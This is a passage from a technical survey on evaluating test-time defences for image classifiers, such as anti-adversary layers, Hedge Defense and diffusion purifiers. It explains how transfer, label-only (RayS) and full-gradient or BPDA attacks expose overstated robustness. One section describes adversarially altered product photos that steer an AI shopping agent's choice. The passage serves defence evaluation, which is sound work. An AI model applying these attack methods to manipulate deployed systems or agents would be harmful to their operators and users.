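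A bigger problem is that the bound is only an upper limit on the number of queries SimBA needs to reach an image where the gradient is small. SimBA may get there much sooner, with or without the layer, so a higher limit doesn't show that the attack takes longer. (A small gradient doesn't mean the image is misclassified, either.) In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make the same objection to an analysis of a random-noise defence, because the analysis needed lower bounds and had only upper ones.

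### Submitting images made on the static model

Alfarra and colleagues accept that any image that fools the static model also fools the defended one. Croce and colleagues tested this on the AWP model by running AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD on the static model and submitting the resulting images unchanged to the defended one. Accuracy was 63.7% for both models, whereas Alfarra and colleagues had reported 79.2% for the defence. PGD with cross-entropy is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which together reduce the static model's accuracy to 60.53%.

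The attacker needs the static model's weights for this. All the adversarially trained models in Alfarra and colleagues' tests had published weights, so a real attacker could have downloaded them. If the weights are private, the attacker needs a substitute. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, describe training one either on the original training data and labels or on the labels the defended model returns for images the attacker sends it. They attacked nine defences with such substitutes, and seven improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. None of the nine was a nudge of the kind discussed here, but a nudge that preserves labels would do nothing to stop this attack, because the attacker would be training on exactly the labels that the static model gives.

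In Mądry and colleagues' tests, images from a substitute that was itself adversarially trained lowered accuracy far more than images from an ordinarily trained one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that images from adversarially trained models transfer significantly better. RobustBench publishes many such models, and Croce and colleagues recommend it as a source of substitutes.

A defence that looks strong against query attacks can therefore be weak against transferred images. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports this contrast and concludes that query attacks alone don't measure real-world robustness. Its evidence is that no model had a transferability of zero, where transferability is one minus accuracy on the transferred images. This is weak evidence, because the measure also counts any mistakes the model would have made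 on the clean images.

Transferred images can also defeat other defences that rely on the model's first prediction. Kulkarni and Weng's defence runs the classifier twice and, on the second run, keeps mainly the neurons that matter for the class predicted on the first. In a version without random noise, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.17% to 59.00%. When they also attacked it with images computed on the static model, worst-case accuracy was 56.12%, the same as with no defence. They then added noise to the first run to make its prediction harder to control, and kept a worst-case gain of 1.34 points.

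### How RayS searches with labels alone

A label-only attacker can't tell whether a small change has made the model less confident. The label changes only at a decision boundary, so the attacker has to look for the boundary. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does this by measuring how far the boundary is from the clean image in different directions.

RayS considers only directions that move each pixel up or down by the same amount, because strong attacks under a per-pixel budget usually end at the corners of the allowed cube. It starts with the direction that moves every pixel up.

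1. Flip the direction of one block of pixels. The first block is the whole image, and later blocks are halves, quarters and so on.
2. Move the clean image in the new direction by the shortest distance to the boundary found so far, and query the label.
3. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction. The boundary is no closer that way.
4. If the label is wrong, use a binary search to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the direction.
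5. Repeat until the distance is within the attack budget or the queries run out.

The check in line 2 costs one query and saves a full binary search for most directions. RayS has no step size to tune and never estimates a gradient. (Anyone implementing it should note that the paper's pseudocode prints the two branches of the binary search the wrong way round.)

The three-pixel cat from the earlier toy example has pixel values of 100, 150 and 200 and a cat logit of 2.00, and the budget is 8 levels. When RayS tries its first direction, it has no earlier distance to improve on, so it checks that direction at the end of the pixel range.

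| Direction | Label at the check | Distance to the boundary (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels down | Dog | 20.0 |
| Pixel 1 up, pixels 2 and 3 down | Dog | 6.7 |
| All pixels up | Cat | Not measured |

The second direction reaches the boundary within 8 levels, so the attack succeeds. If a nudge never changes the predicted label, RayS follows the same path with or without it.

Croce and colleagues attacked the AWP model with RayS, limited to 10,000 queries, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. That is more than 12 points below the claimed 79.2%, even though the attack used no weights, substitute model or scores.

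Kulkarni and Weng later retested the layer on three other adversarially trained models. They used nine attacks, including RayS and several sets of transferred images, and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded on it. The layer changed accuracy by −0.01, 0.00 and −0.01 percentage points.

RayS is less reliable against randomised defences. Near the boundary, Hedge Defense can return different labels for the same image, which can mislead RayS's binary search. Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their tests because even a little randomness can defeat such attacks. High accuracy under RayS is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust. This caveat doesn't apply to the anti-adversary layer, which has no randomness.

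### Why the first label-only test missed this

Alfarra and colleagues had already tried two label-only attacks on the AWP model, using 100 images. The model classified 88 of the clean images correctly. Under Boundary Attack, accuracy was 86.0% both with and without the layer. Under QEBA, it was 85.0% without the layer and 86.0% with it, a difference of one image that they call a "notable improvement".

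The attacks found adversarial images for only two or three of every 100 images, while AutoAttack finds them for roughly 27 of every 100 on the same static model. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra and colleagues used the attack incorrectly or ran too few iterations.

Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image and moves along the decision boundary toward the clean one. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its query efficiency as relatively low. Chen and Gu found that results depend heavily on which label-only attack is used. They attacked a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, with 87.4% clean accuracy, using up to 40,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 85.1% under SignOPT, 76.8% under HopSkipJump and 54.0% under RayS. PGD, which had access to the weights, reduced accuracy to 50.6%.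 SignOPT and HopSkipJump were designed mainly for straight-line distance and do much worse under a per-pixel budget.

Accuracy was 86.0% both with and without the layer, which is a useful clue because we would expect this result from a defence that keeps every label.

### Transfer tests that mostly submit clean images

A transfer test can also make a defended model look much more robust than it is, because AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails. By default, it also returns the original when the model already misclassified the clean image. Neither behaviour affects the static model's measured accuracy.

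SODEF, a 2021 defence by Kang and colleagues, shows the size of the error. It gives the classifier an extra layer that solves a differential equation, meant to damp the effect of small input changes. They added it to a TRADES model and reported a robust accuracy of 57.76%, compared with 53.69% for the static model. Their tests included AutoAttack images transferred from the static model.

Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer test on 1,000 images. They then replaced AutoAttack's output with images from 100-step PGD attacks, which tried to maximise three different losses on every test image. They kept the final images even when the static model still classified them correctly.

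| Model and attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Static model, AutoAttack | 53.9 |
| SODEF, AutoAttack's output | 60.9 |
| SODEF, high-loss images | 52.2 |

A seven-point gain became a small loss. TRADES classifies about 85% of clean images correctly, so AutoAttack must have found adversarial images for only about 31% of the test set and left the other 69% or so clean. The images it changed may also be easy to correct, because AutoAttack doesn't try to make a wrong prediction more confident.

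Perturbed images from failed attacks can reveal that a defence turns correct predictions into wrong ones, but clean copies of those images mostly can't. The anti-adversary layer is a special case because it keeps the static model's labels, so even AutoAttack's output gives the correct accuracy, which is the static model's.

The same error inflated the results for the reverse attack by Mao and colleagues, which restores a contrastive objective. In Croce and colleagues' replication, the defence's accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack's output and 63.9% on high-loss images. The latter was still 4.5 points above the static model's 59.4%, and this gain disappeared only when the attack went through the whole defence. High-loss transfers are therefore a necessary test, but they can't establish that a defence that changes labels is robust.

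An evaluator can catch the error by counting how many submitted images are identical to the originals.

### An attacker with scores, few queries and no similar model

The layer might still help against an attacker who sees scores, can't make many queries and has no similar model to transfer from. Fu and colleagues studied a closely related setting, although they didn't test the anti-adversary layer. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with Square Attack, limited to 2,500 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. They used 1,000 test images that the undefended model classified correctly.

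Two of the defences Fu and colleagues compared, AAA and their own Dashed Line Defense, alter the scores after classification without changing the image or the label. AAA makes the reported loss rise over some ranges where the true loss falls. Dashed Line Defense splits each range into narrow alternating pieces, so that the attacker can't tell which way the true loss is moving. They also tried three adaptive versions of the attack. One switches between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever it gets stuck, and the other two sometimes accept a candidate that looks worse. These are the results for a WideResNet-50.

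| Defence | No attack (%) | Standard attack (%) | Worst of the four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random noise of 0.02 on the input | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, linear version | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

Distorting the scores can therefore hold up against some adaptive attackers, but AAA's collapse shows that a high figure under a standard attack, such as Alfarra and colleagues' 72.7%, proves little. If an operator only wants to hide useful scores, altering them after classification adds almost no computation, while the layer's gradient steps add more.

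However, an attacker who receives scores also receives the label, and can use the label alone. Fu and colleagues state that their defence neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks. Chen and Gu's RayS, with the same attack budget of 0.05, broke 99.8% of images on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries. The successful attacks took 574 queries on average, so at most 23% of them can have needed more than 2,500. RayS broke the same share of images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where half of the successful attacks took fewer than 350 queries. Fu and Alfarra tested different networks, but a defence that leaves the labels unchanged would not have affected the search.

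Newer label-only attacks need fewer queries, especially if the attacker has a substitute model, even a rough one. Ma and colleagues improve on SignOPT, which tests q small changes of direction with one query each and combines the answers into an estimated gradient. On an image with d pixel values, the estimate's average cosine similarity to the true gradient is about √(2q/(πd)). With 200 queries and a 224 by 224 colour image, the similarity is about 0.03. If one of the 200 directions comes from a substitute model and has a similarity of 0.3 to the true gradient, their formula gives 0.05. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a method that speeds up the search itself and can also use several substitutes, and reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods.

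For an ordinary model, then, the layer helps only if the attacker is limited to a few hundred queries or doesn't think to ignore the scores. An adversarially trained model takes longer to attack this way (AWP still had 66.6% accuracy after 10,000 RayS queries), but that resistance comes from its training. An operator worried about score-based attacks could return labels without scores and would not need the layer to hide them.

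## Attacking through the nudge with gradients

Transferred images can't show whether a nudge that changes labels is robust, so the attacker also has to search for images that stay misclassified after the nudge. An attacker who has the weights can do this with gradients, provided they account for the nudge when computing them.

### The gradient of the whole defence

Let u = x' + R(x') be the nudged image, and let g be the gradient of the true class's loss at u. The attacker controls x' and needs to know how the loss changes when x' changes. Raising a pixel of x' raises the same pixel of u by the same amount, but it can also alter the nudge at every other pixel. Let J be the matrix that records this response, so that J_ij is the rate at which the nudge at pixel i changes with pixel j of x'. The chain rule then gives

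∇_{x'} L(f(x' + R(x')), y) = g + Jᵀg

BPDA runs the real defence forward, then uses a simpler function in its place when computing gradients. If a defence returns an image close to its input, the simplest choice is the identity function, which treats u as if it were x' plus a constant. This keeps g and drops Jᵀg. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

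Using the real defence on the forward pass still matters. Athalye and colleagues found that using the simpler function on both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. Even the crudest BPDA attack differs from an attack on the static model, because it takes the gradient at the nudged image instead of the received one.

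### When the identity is exact

Hedge Defense, SOAP and the anti-adversary layer all use signed steps. If Q is the loss that the defence lowers, each step is

u_{k+1} = u_k − α · sign(∇Q(u_k))

The sign function is constant except where its input crosses zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change to x' therefore shifts u_0, u_1 and every later image by the same amount, leaving the nudge unchanged. J is therefore zero, so automatic differentiation of the whole defence returns g, as BPDA does.

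Projection onto the defence budget doesn't change this, because it sets the nudge to ε_d or −ε_d for some pixels, and those values are also constants. A random start adds another constant.

The exception is a pixel that the defence clips at black or white. If the nudge would take a pixel past 255, small changes by the attacker leave its final value at 255, so J_ii is −1 and the pixel's exact gradient is zero. BPDA ignores the clipping and keeps g_i. This can help the attacker, because an attack that follows the exact gradient never moves that pixel, even though a larger move might change its final value.

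Wu and colleagues left second derivatives out of their attack on Hedge Defense. These derivatives contribute nothing when the steps are signed, so leaving them out can't explain why the attack was weak.

### When the dropped term matters

A defence can instead step along the raw gradient, without taking its sign:

u_{k+1} = u_k − η∇Q(u_k)

Here η is a constant. The nudge now responds smoothly to the attacker's changes. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, derive the response of a single step, which is I − ηH_k, where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of Q at u_k. Over K steps the attacker's gradient is

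(I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) … (I − ηH_{K−1}) g

For a CIFAR-10 image, each H_k has more than nine million entries. The attacker never needs to build the full matrix, because software can compute the product of H_k and a vector directly with a few extra passes through the network.

A two-pixel example shows what happens without these terms. Suppose the margin of the true class is 0.3u₁ − 0.1u₂ − 19, and the defence lowers Q = ½(u₁ − u₂)², which measures how much the pixels differ. With η = ½, a single step replaces both pixels with their average. The clean image is (100, 100) and the attack budget is 8 levels.

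| | Received image | Static margin | Nudged image | Margin after nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (100, 100) | 1.0 | (100, 100) | 1.0 |
| Attack with identity BPDA | (92, 108) | −2.2 | (100, 100) | 1.0 |
| Attack with the full gradient | (92, 92) | −0.6 | (92, 92) | −0.6 |

With BPDA, the attacker lowers pixel 1 and raises pixel 2, because each change reduces the margin according to BPDA's gradient, but the defence's averaging cancels the changes out. The full gradient of the margin accounts for the averaging, which spreads each change over both pixels. This gradient is (0.1, 0.1), so the attacker lowers both pixels and the attack succeeds.

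Running BPDA for longer would not help here, since every step points to the same corner. This matters when evaluating defences such as *PurSAMERE* (2026), which purifies images by optimisation. The paper uses BPDA because projection, clipping and iteration make the purifier hard to differentiate. It acknowledges that the resulting gradient is approximate and compensates with up to 200 attack steps. Extra steps can average out errors that vary between steps, but they can't correct for a gradient term that is missing from every step.

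The full gradient also has a weakness, because it involves a product of many matrices, which can shrink or grow very quickly. If each of 20 steps halves a component of the gradient, about a millionth of it remains. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it ends up more than 3,000 times as large. The attacker's signed step ignores the overall scale, but rounding error can outweigh a component that has nearly vanished, and a component that has grown very large can outweigh the rest.

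Athalye and colleagues suggest avoiding the loop by searching only among images that the defence leaves unchanged. In the two-pixel example, these are the images whose pixels are equal, (z, z), and their margin is 0.2z − 19. The attacker can make the margin negative by lowering z to 92, without computing second derivatives. For a deep network, the unchanged images rarely have such a simple formula.

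### Exact gradients that still mislead

An exact gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the two-pixel defence takes four signed steps of 2 levels instead of one raw step. If the attacker submits (97, 103), the nudged image is (101, 99). Submitting (95, 105) gives (99, 101), so the nudged image changes by the same amount as the submitted one, as the derivative predicts. But submitting (93, 107) gives (101, 99) again, because the final step changed sign between the last two images and shifted each nudged pixel 4 levels from the value the derivative predicts.

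The gradient does not account for these jumps. It keeps pointing toward a lower pixel 1 and a higher pixel 2, although the defence undoes almost all of the change and the margin stays positive throughout. The gradients are therefore obfuscated even though they are exact, and the attack misses the adversarial image at (92, 92), which still exists because the defence leaves equal pixels alone.

The attacker can get round this by replacing the identity in BPDA's backward pass with a function that averages the two pixels, which would give the right direction. Alternatively, the attacker can measure the jumps by comparing the loss at images several levels apart. Even when they had the weights, Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only scores or labels could sometimes optimise a loss that was difficult to differentiate.

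Both problems occur in real defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them resisted attacks that computed gradients through the compression, but its robust accuracy fell sharply when the attacker used the identity function or a trained network for the backward pass. For the defences that didn't hide their gradients, the true gradient gave the strongest attack or close to it, although at a budget of 16/255 the trained network sometimes did better.

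The anti-adversary layer, with its very large steps, is an extreme case of an exact but unhelpful gradient.

### Losing the gradient by accident

An attacker may intend to use the full gradient and still get only the identity approximation. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, normally returns a gradient as fixed numbers. To differentiate that gradient again, the programmer must set the create_graph option. If a defence's code computes its steps without that option, the attack treats each step as a constant, which amounts to BPDA with an identity backward pass. The program gives no error message, and the defence looks robust.

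This mistake is harmless for a nudge made of signed steps, because the missing term is zero, but that term can be very large for other optimisation loops. Wesego and Rooshenas re-evaluated two versions of CLIPure, a 2025 defence that optimises against CLIP or a generative model before classifying. They ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and kept the gradient through the inner loop.

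| Version | Reported robust accuracy (%) | With gradients tracked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | 91.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 88.0 | 0.0 |

On these figures, all of the reported robustness came from the attack used to measure it. Wesego and Rooshenas compare their results with the published ones and don't report running both versions of the code themselves, so some other difference in the set-up may have contributed. They also propose a competing defence. But small differences in settings are unlikely to explain a fall from about 90% to zero.

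They stress that EOT can't repair a broken gradient. Averaging over more random runs reduces noise, but each run is missing the same term.

Their own evaluation shows that the choice of gradient still matters. Their purifier contains an instruction that deliberately blocks part of the gradient, and removing it lowered robust accuracy only from 88.27% to 86.51%. But that attack still approximated the purifier's gradient in one step. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the full optimisation, accuracy was 71.09%. The AutoAttack test used a different attack and only 128 images, so the gradient may not account for all of the 17-point drop from 88.27%.

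### Assembling the attack

Croce and colleagues built most of their attacks on optimising defences from a few existing techniques. An attack that combines them runs as follows.

1. Start from a random image within ε_a of the clean image x.
2. Run the defence on the current image x' and keep the intermediate images u_1 to u_K. If the full nudge is too slow, use fewer steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the true class's loss at u_K. For a nudge that uses raw gradients, carry it back through each step.
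4. If the defence is random, repeat lines 2 and 3 with fresh random draws and average the gradients.
5. Move each pixel by a signed step and project the image back to within ε_a of x.
6. Submit the image to the full defence and check whether the prediction is wrong.
7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 for the chosen number of steps, then start again with other random starts, losses and target classes.

If the gradient at u_K doesn't lead anywhere, the attacker can average over the intermediate images:

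ĝ = (1/K) Σ_k ∇L(f(u_k), y)

This pushes every image along the defence's path toward misclassification. An attack that targets only u_K may cause a wrong prediction there, but the defence may take a slightly different path on the next image and escape the misclassification. Escaping is harder if every image along the path is misclassified. The early images also lie close to x', where the gradient is more relevant to the changes the attacker can make.

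EOT, in line 4, replaces the gradient from one random run with an average over n runs:

∇E_s[ L(f(x' + R_s(x')), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ_s ∇L(f(x' + R_s(x')), y)

Here s is the random draw. Noise in the average falls with the square root of n, so 16 runs leave half as much noise as 4 runs. The formula assumes that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which holds for smooth functions but can fail when the output jumps. In the signed two-pixel example, EOT would return the same misleading direction as a single run.

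An evaluator can also remove the randomness by fixing the seed. That gives the attacker more power than the usual threat model allows, but it separates the effect of the optimisation from that of the noise.

Using fewer defence steps in line 2 also shortens the chain of gradients, and line 6 tests the images on the defence with all its steps.

The attack changes the loss in line 7 in case the current one has saturated or favours the wrong kind of adversarial image. Croce and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, a margin between logits, and the scaled difference of logits from AutoAttack, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.

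### What the attacks found

The papers on the four defences below report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Croce and colleagues attacked each defence with AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Defence | Reported (%) | Static model (%) | Re-evaluated (%) | Deciding technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.70 | 63.0 | 61.0 | BPDA with EOT, through a five-step nudge |
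| SOAP | 51.02 | 0.0 | 3.7 | BPDA averaged over intermediate images |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 49.3 | 43.8 | BPDA through the whole defence |
| Reverse attack | 63.83 | 59.4 | 58.4 | BPDA with EOT |

None of the three defences built on an adversarially trained model improved on it. The comparisons used 1,000 test images, so a loss of a point or two is weak evidence that a defence does harm. The evidence that the defences don't help is much clearer, especially since a stronger attack could only lower the defended models' accuracy further.

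**Hedge Defense.** Wu and colleagues attacked their own defence using BPDA with a single random start at each step, and RST kept 65.78% accuracy. Croce and colleagues added EOT, several target classes and adversarial images transferred from the static model (RST without the defence). They measured 59.2%, the same as for the static model. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from EOT.

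They tested three models. The middle columns show the defended model's accuracy under each set of images. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either attack succeeded.

| Underlying model | Static (%) | Transferred images (%) | Through the nudge (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| RST | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

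Hedge Defense seemed to gain between 3 and 9 points against transferred images. Attacking through the nudge removed nearly all of this gain on every model. The largest apparent gain was on the weakest model, where the nudge had the most errors to undo.

SOAP's reported accuracy of 51.02% came from a test with a one-step attack computed on the static model. Croce and colleagues repeated that test and measured 54.5%, which suggests that their copy of the defence was at least as strong as the original. They then ran 1,000 attack steps through the nudge, averaging gradients over its intermediate images, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. SOAP's training doesn't include adversarial images, so the model had little robustness without the nudge.

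The table below shows how much AID-purifier's result depends on whether the attack includes the nudge. The budget was 8/255 for the first two datasets and 12/255 for SVHN.

| Dataset | Static model (%) | Defended, transferred images (%) | Defended, attack through the nudge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

Plain BPDA was enough here, without EOT or averaging over the path. On SVHN, the defence still did better than its unusually weak static model. But running the attack for 1,000 steps with ten restarts lowered the defence's accuracy under attack from 29.1% to 25.0%, so the first attack had not converged.

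Mao and colleagues' reverse attack defence is random because it draws new crops and colour changes for each image. Croce and colleagues averaged over 16 runs and measured 58.4% accuracy. With a fixed seed and no averaging, accuracy fell to 56.4%. The randomness therefore added about two points, and the optimisation alone left the model three points below its static version.

Their test used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512 to fit on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defence. They also let the attacker alter the whole batch, because the released code compares each image with others in its batch. This could have given the attacker an unfair advantage, so they built a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden. In that version, the defence did no better than the static model, even against transferred images.

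### Why the original adaptive attacks failed

In the papers on SOAP, AID-purifier and the reverse attack, the attacker who knows about the defence adds the defence's objective to the loss but never runs the defence. Shi and colleagues call the weight on this objective β.

In the two-pixel example with the raw-gradient step, using Q as the auxiliary loss and the negative margin as the classification loss, this attack works only if β is greater than 1/60. With a smaller β, the pixels still differ enough for the nudge to correct the classification. An attack on the full defence doesn't require choosing β.

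Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the entire defence whenever it is differentiable and avoiding extra loss terms unless they are necessary. They also recommend a consistent loss, one where a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The combined loss is not consistent, because it can rise when the auxiliary loss falls even if the nudged image is no closer to being misclassified.

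Sometimes the correct attack takes almost no extra work. In 2021, Qian and colleagues reported 65.07% robust accuracy for a defence that nudges the image with a single step to make a discriminator more likely to classify it as clean. Croce and colleagues changed the defence's code only to let gradients flow through that step. With 100 restarts, their attack reduced accuracy to 12.6%, compared with 7.7% for the static model.

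### The objection that such attacks cost too much

Defenders sometimes argue that nobody could attack through the whole defence. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) argued this about a defence that optimises small corrections to a network's internal activations. They said that an attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero, and that the gradient of the optimisation was too hard to compute.

Croce and colleagues reject both arguments. A defence can make corrections and still give the wrong answer, so the attacker doesn't need to remove them. The attacker also doesn't need the exact gradient. Croce and colleagues treated the optimised corrections as constants, which is the identity approximation again, and ran the same 20-step PGD attack. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

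Memory is a more serious obstacle to exact gradients, because the computer has to store the results of every step until it works backward through them. In an example from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five steps of a 2 GB generative model need up to 25 GB of memory. An attacker can save memory by recomputing each step's results when they are needed, as *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) does.

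Exact gradients are already in use on larger images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks purifiers that clean images of web pages before an AI agent acts on them. The attack carries gradients through every call to the generative model, averages over the model's noise, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5. The check covered only 20 pages and both estimates are imprecise, but even an attacker with exact gradients evidently needs to confirm that the attack has converged.

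The remaining difficulty for the attacker is computing time. Croce and colleagues suggest that a defence could benefit from being slow if attacking it took even more computation. For SOAP, each attack step takes about as much computation as classifying one image with the defence, plus the attacker's own gradients. A 1,000-step attack therefore takes somewhat more computation than defending 1,000 ordinary images. The attacker does this only for images worth attacking, while the operator must run the defence on every image.

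## Purifying with a generative model instead of the classifier's own gradient

Most of the defences described so far change the image in a direction set by the classifier or a network attached to it. Purification instead uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to move the received image toward one that is more likely under that model. A separate classifier, usually trained without adversarial images, then labels the result.

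A purifier works without a pseudo-label, so the image isn't tied to the class the attacker chose, and the nudge can raise true robust accuracy. But as with AID-purifier, the result can be a convincing image of the wrong class.

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. Removing noise turns out to be a gradient step. If y is an image with added noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the clean image is

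D(y, σ) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

where p_σ(y) is the probability density of noisy images at that noise level. The denoiser therefore moves y toward more likely images, with σ² as the step size.

### DiffPure and its noise level

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known diffusion purifier, DiffPure, in 2022. It works as follows.

1. Choose a noise level t.
2. Mix the received image x' with Gaussian noise ε, giving x_t = √ā_t · x' + √(1 − ā_t) · ε. The factor ā_t falls from 1 toward 0 as t rises.
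3. Denoise x_t in many small steps until the noise level is back to zero. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Classify the result.

DiffPure has no projection, so the noise level, rather than a defence budget ε_d, controls how far the result can end up from x'. More noise allows a greater distance.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens at each extreme. Suppose cats cluster around −10 and dogs around 10, each with a standard deviation of 2. The static model wrongly puts its boundary at −7, so an attacker can get a typical cat labelled "dog" by moving it 4, to −6. The purifier adds noise with standard deviation σ, assumes the image belongs to the nearer class, and moves it to the most likely clean position for that class.

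| Noise σ | Clean cat misclassified (%) | Attacked cat misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 10 | 16 | 27 |

With σ at 1, the denoiser stays close to the received image and removes only a fifth of the attacker's shift on average. Raising σ to 10 would remove nearly all of the shift, but the noise often moves the cat closer to the dogs. The purifier helps only because the generative model captures the boundary between cats and dogs more accurately than the classifier does.

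Real purifiers follow the same pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests an AI agent that picks one of five products on a rendered shop page. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 levels per pixel, without knowing about the purifier. With no defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The table gives the noise level as a fraction of the full noising process.

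| Noise level | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

Sixty pages are too few to rank the last three settings under attack, but the rising cost on clean pages is clear.

Some purifiers, such as SSNI, estimate a suitable noise level from each image. In the same test, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount kept 75.0%. The attack used smooth, large-scale changes that resemble ordinary image content, so SSNI's estimate was barely higher for the altered photo than for the clean one.

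### Pulling toward a confident class while denoising

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, bring the classifier back in. They point out that where two classes overlap, the most likely images may lie near the decision boundary, and denoising alone would pull an image toward it. Their method, COUP, adds a second term to the direction of each denoising step:

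∇ log p(x) + λ ∇ log max_y p(y|x)

COUP adds a term that raises the classifier's confidence in whichever class currently scores highest. It also skips the initial noising and denoises the received image directly.

The added term pushes the image in the same direction as the anti-adversary layer, with the pseudo-label recomputed at every step, so it has the same weakness. In the one-dimensional example, the attacked cat at −6 has to get back past the boundary at −7. Suppose the dog logit's lead over the cat logit grows by 1 for each unit moved toward the dogs. At the boundary, the likelihood term pulls toward the cats with strength 0.75, and the confidence term pushes toward the dogs with strength 0.5λ. If λ is above 1.5, the image stops short of the boundary and keeps the wrong label, unless random noise carries it across.

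Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger λ for a more accurate classifier. An ordinary classifier can be very accurate on clean images but almost always wrong on attacked ones, so its clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing λ. The team reports 73.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. However, they computed the attack's gradients with the same approximate method that made DiffPure look stronger than it was.

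### TARO

A purifier can also optimise the image directly, which makes it a close relative of the nudge. The general objective is

min_x ‖x − x'‖² / (2s²) + λR(x)

where s sets how closely the result must match the received image, and R(x) is low for images the diffusion model finds likely. TARO, from Wesego and Rooshenas, builds the second term from two noise levels at once. Its basic version leaves out the first term, so only the learning rate and the number of iterations limit how far the image moves. TARO runs as follows.

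1. Start from the received image.
2. Make one copy with a little noise and another with more, and denoise both. Call the results u_f (fine) and u_c (coarse).
3. Compute the target u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
4. Take a gradient step that reduces the squared distance between the image and the target, holding the target fixed.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 with fresh noise, for 20 iterations in the main CIFAR-10 tests.

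The fine result keeps the details that identify the class, but may also keep part of the attack. The coarse result removes more of both. With γ above 1, the target goes beyond the fine result, away from the coarse one. The main tests use γ = 1.4, so a pixel that is 120 in the coarse result and 130 in the fine one gets a target of 134.

The effect of γ is large. These are CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with a classifier trained only on clean images.

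| γ | Clean (%) | PGD with EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28 | 73.56 |
| 1.0 | 91.46 | 85.93 |
| 1.5 | 93.09 | 87.04 |
| 2.0 | 92.96 | 79.68 |
| 3.0 | 91.46 | 55.79 |

These figures come from a 20-step attack that used the one-step gradient approximation described earlier. The next table compares that attack with AutoAttack using gradients through the full optimisation, on 128 images, for the basic TARO and three other purifiers. Score-Opt-O is an earlier optimiser that uses one noise level at a time. AAOpt adds a second network, trained on adversarial perturbations, to detect whether the difference between the received and purified images looks like an attack. TARO-AA combines that network with TARO's two noise levels.

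| Purifier | PGD, one-step gradient (%) | AutoAttack, full optimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96 | 74.22 |
| AAOpt | 85.12 | 85.54 |
| TARO | 88.27 | 71.09 |
| TARO-AA | 86.91 | 87.50 |

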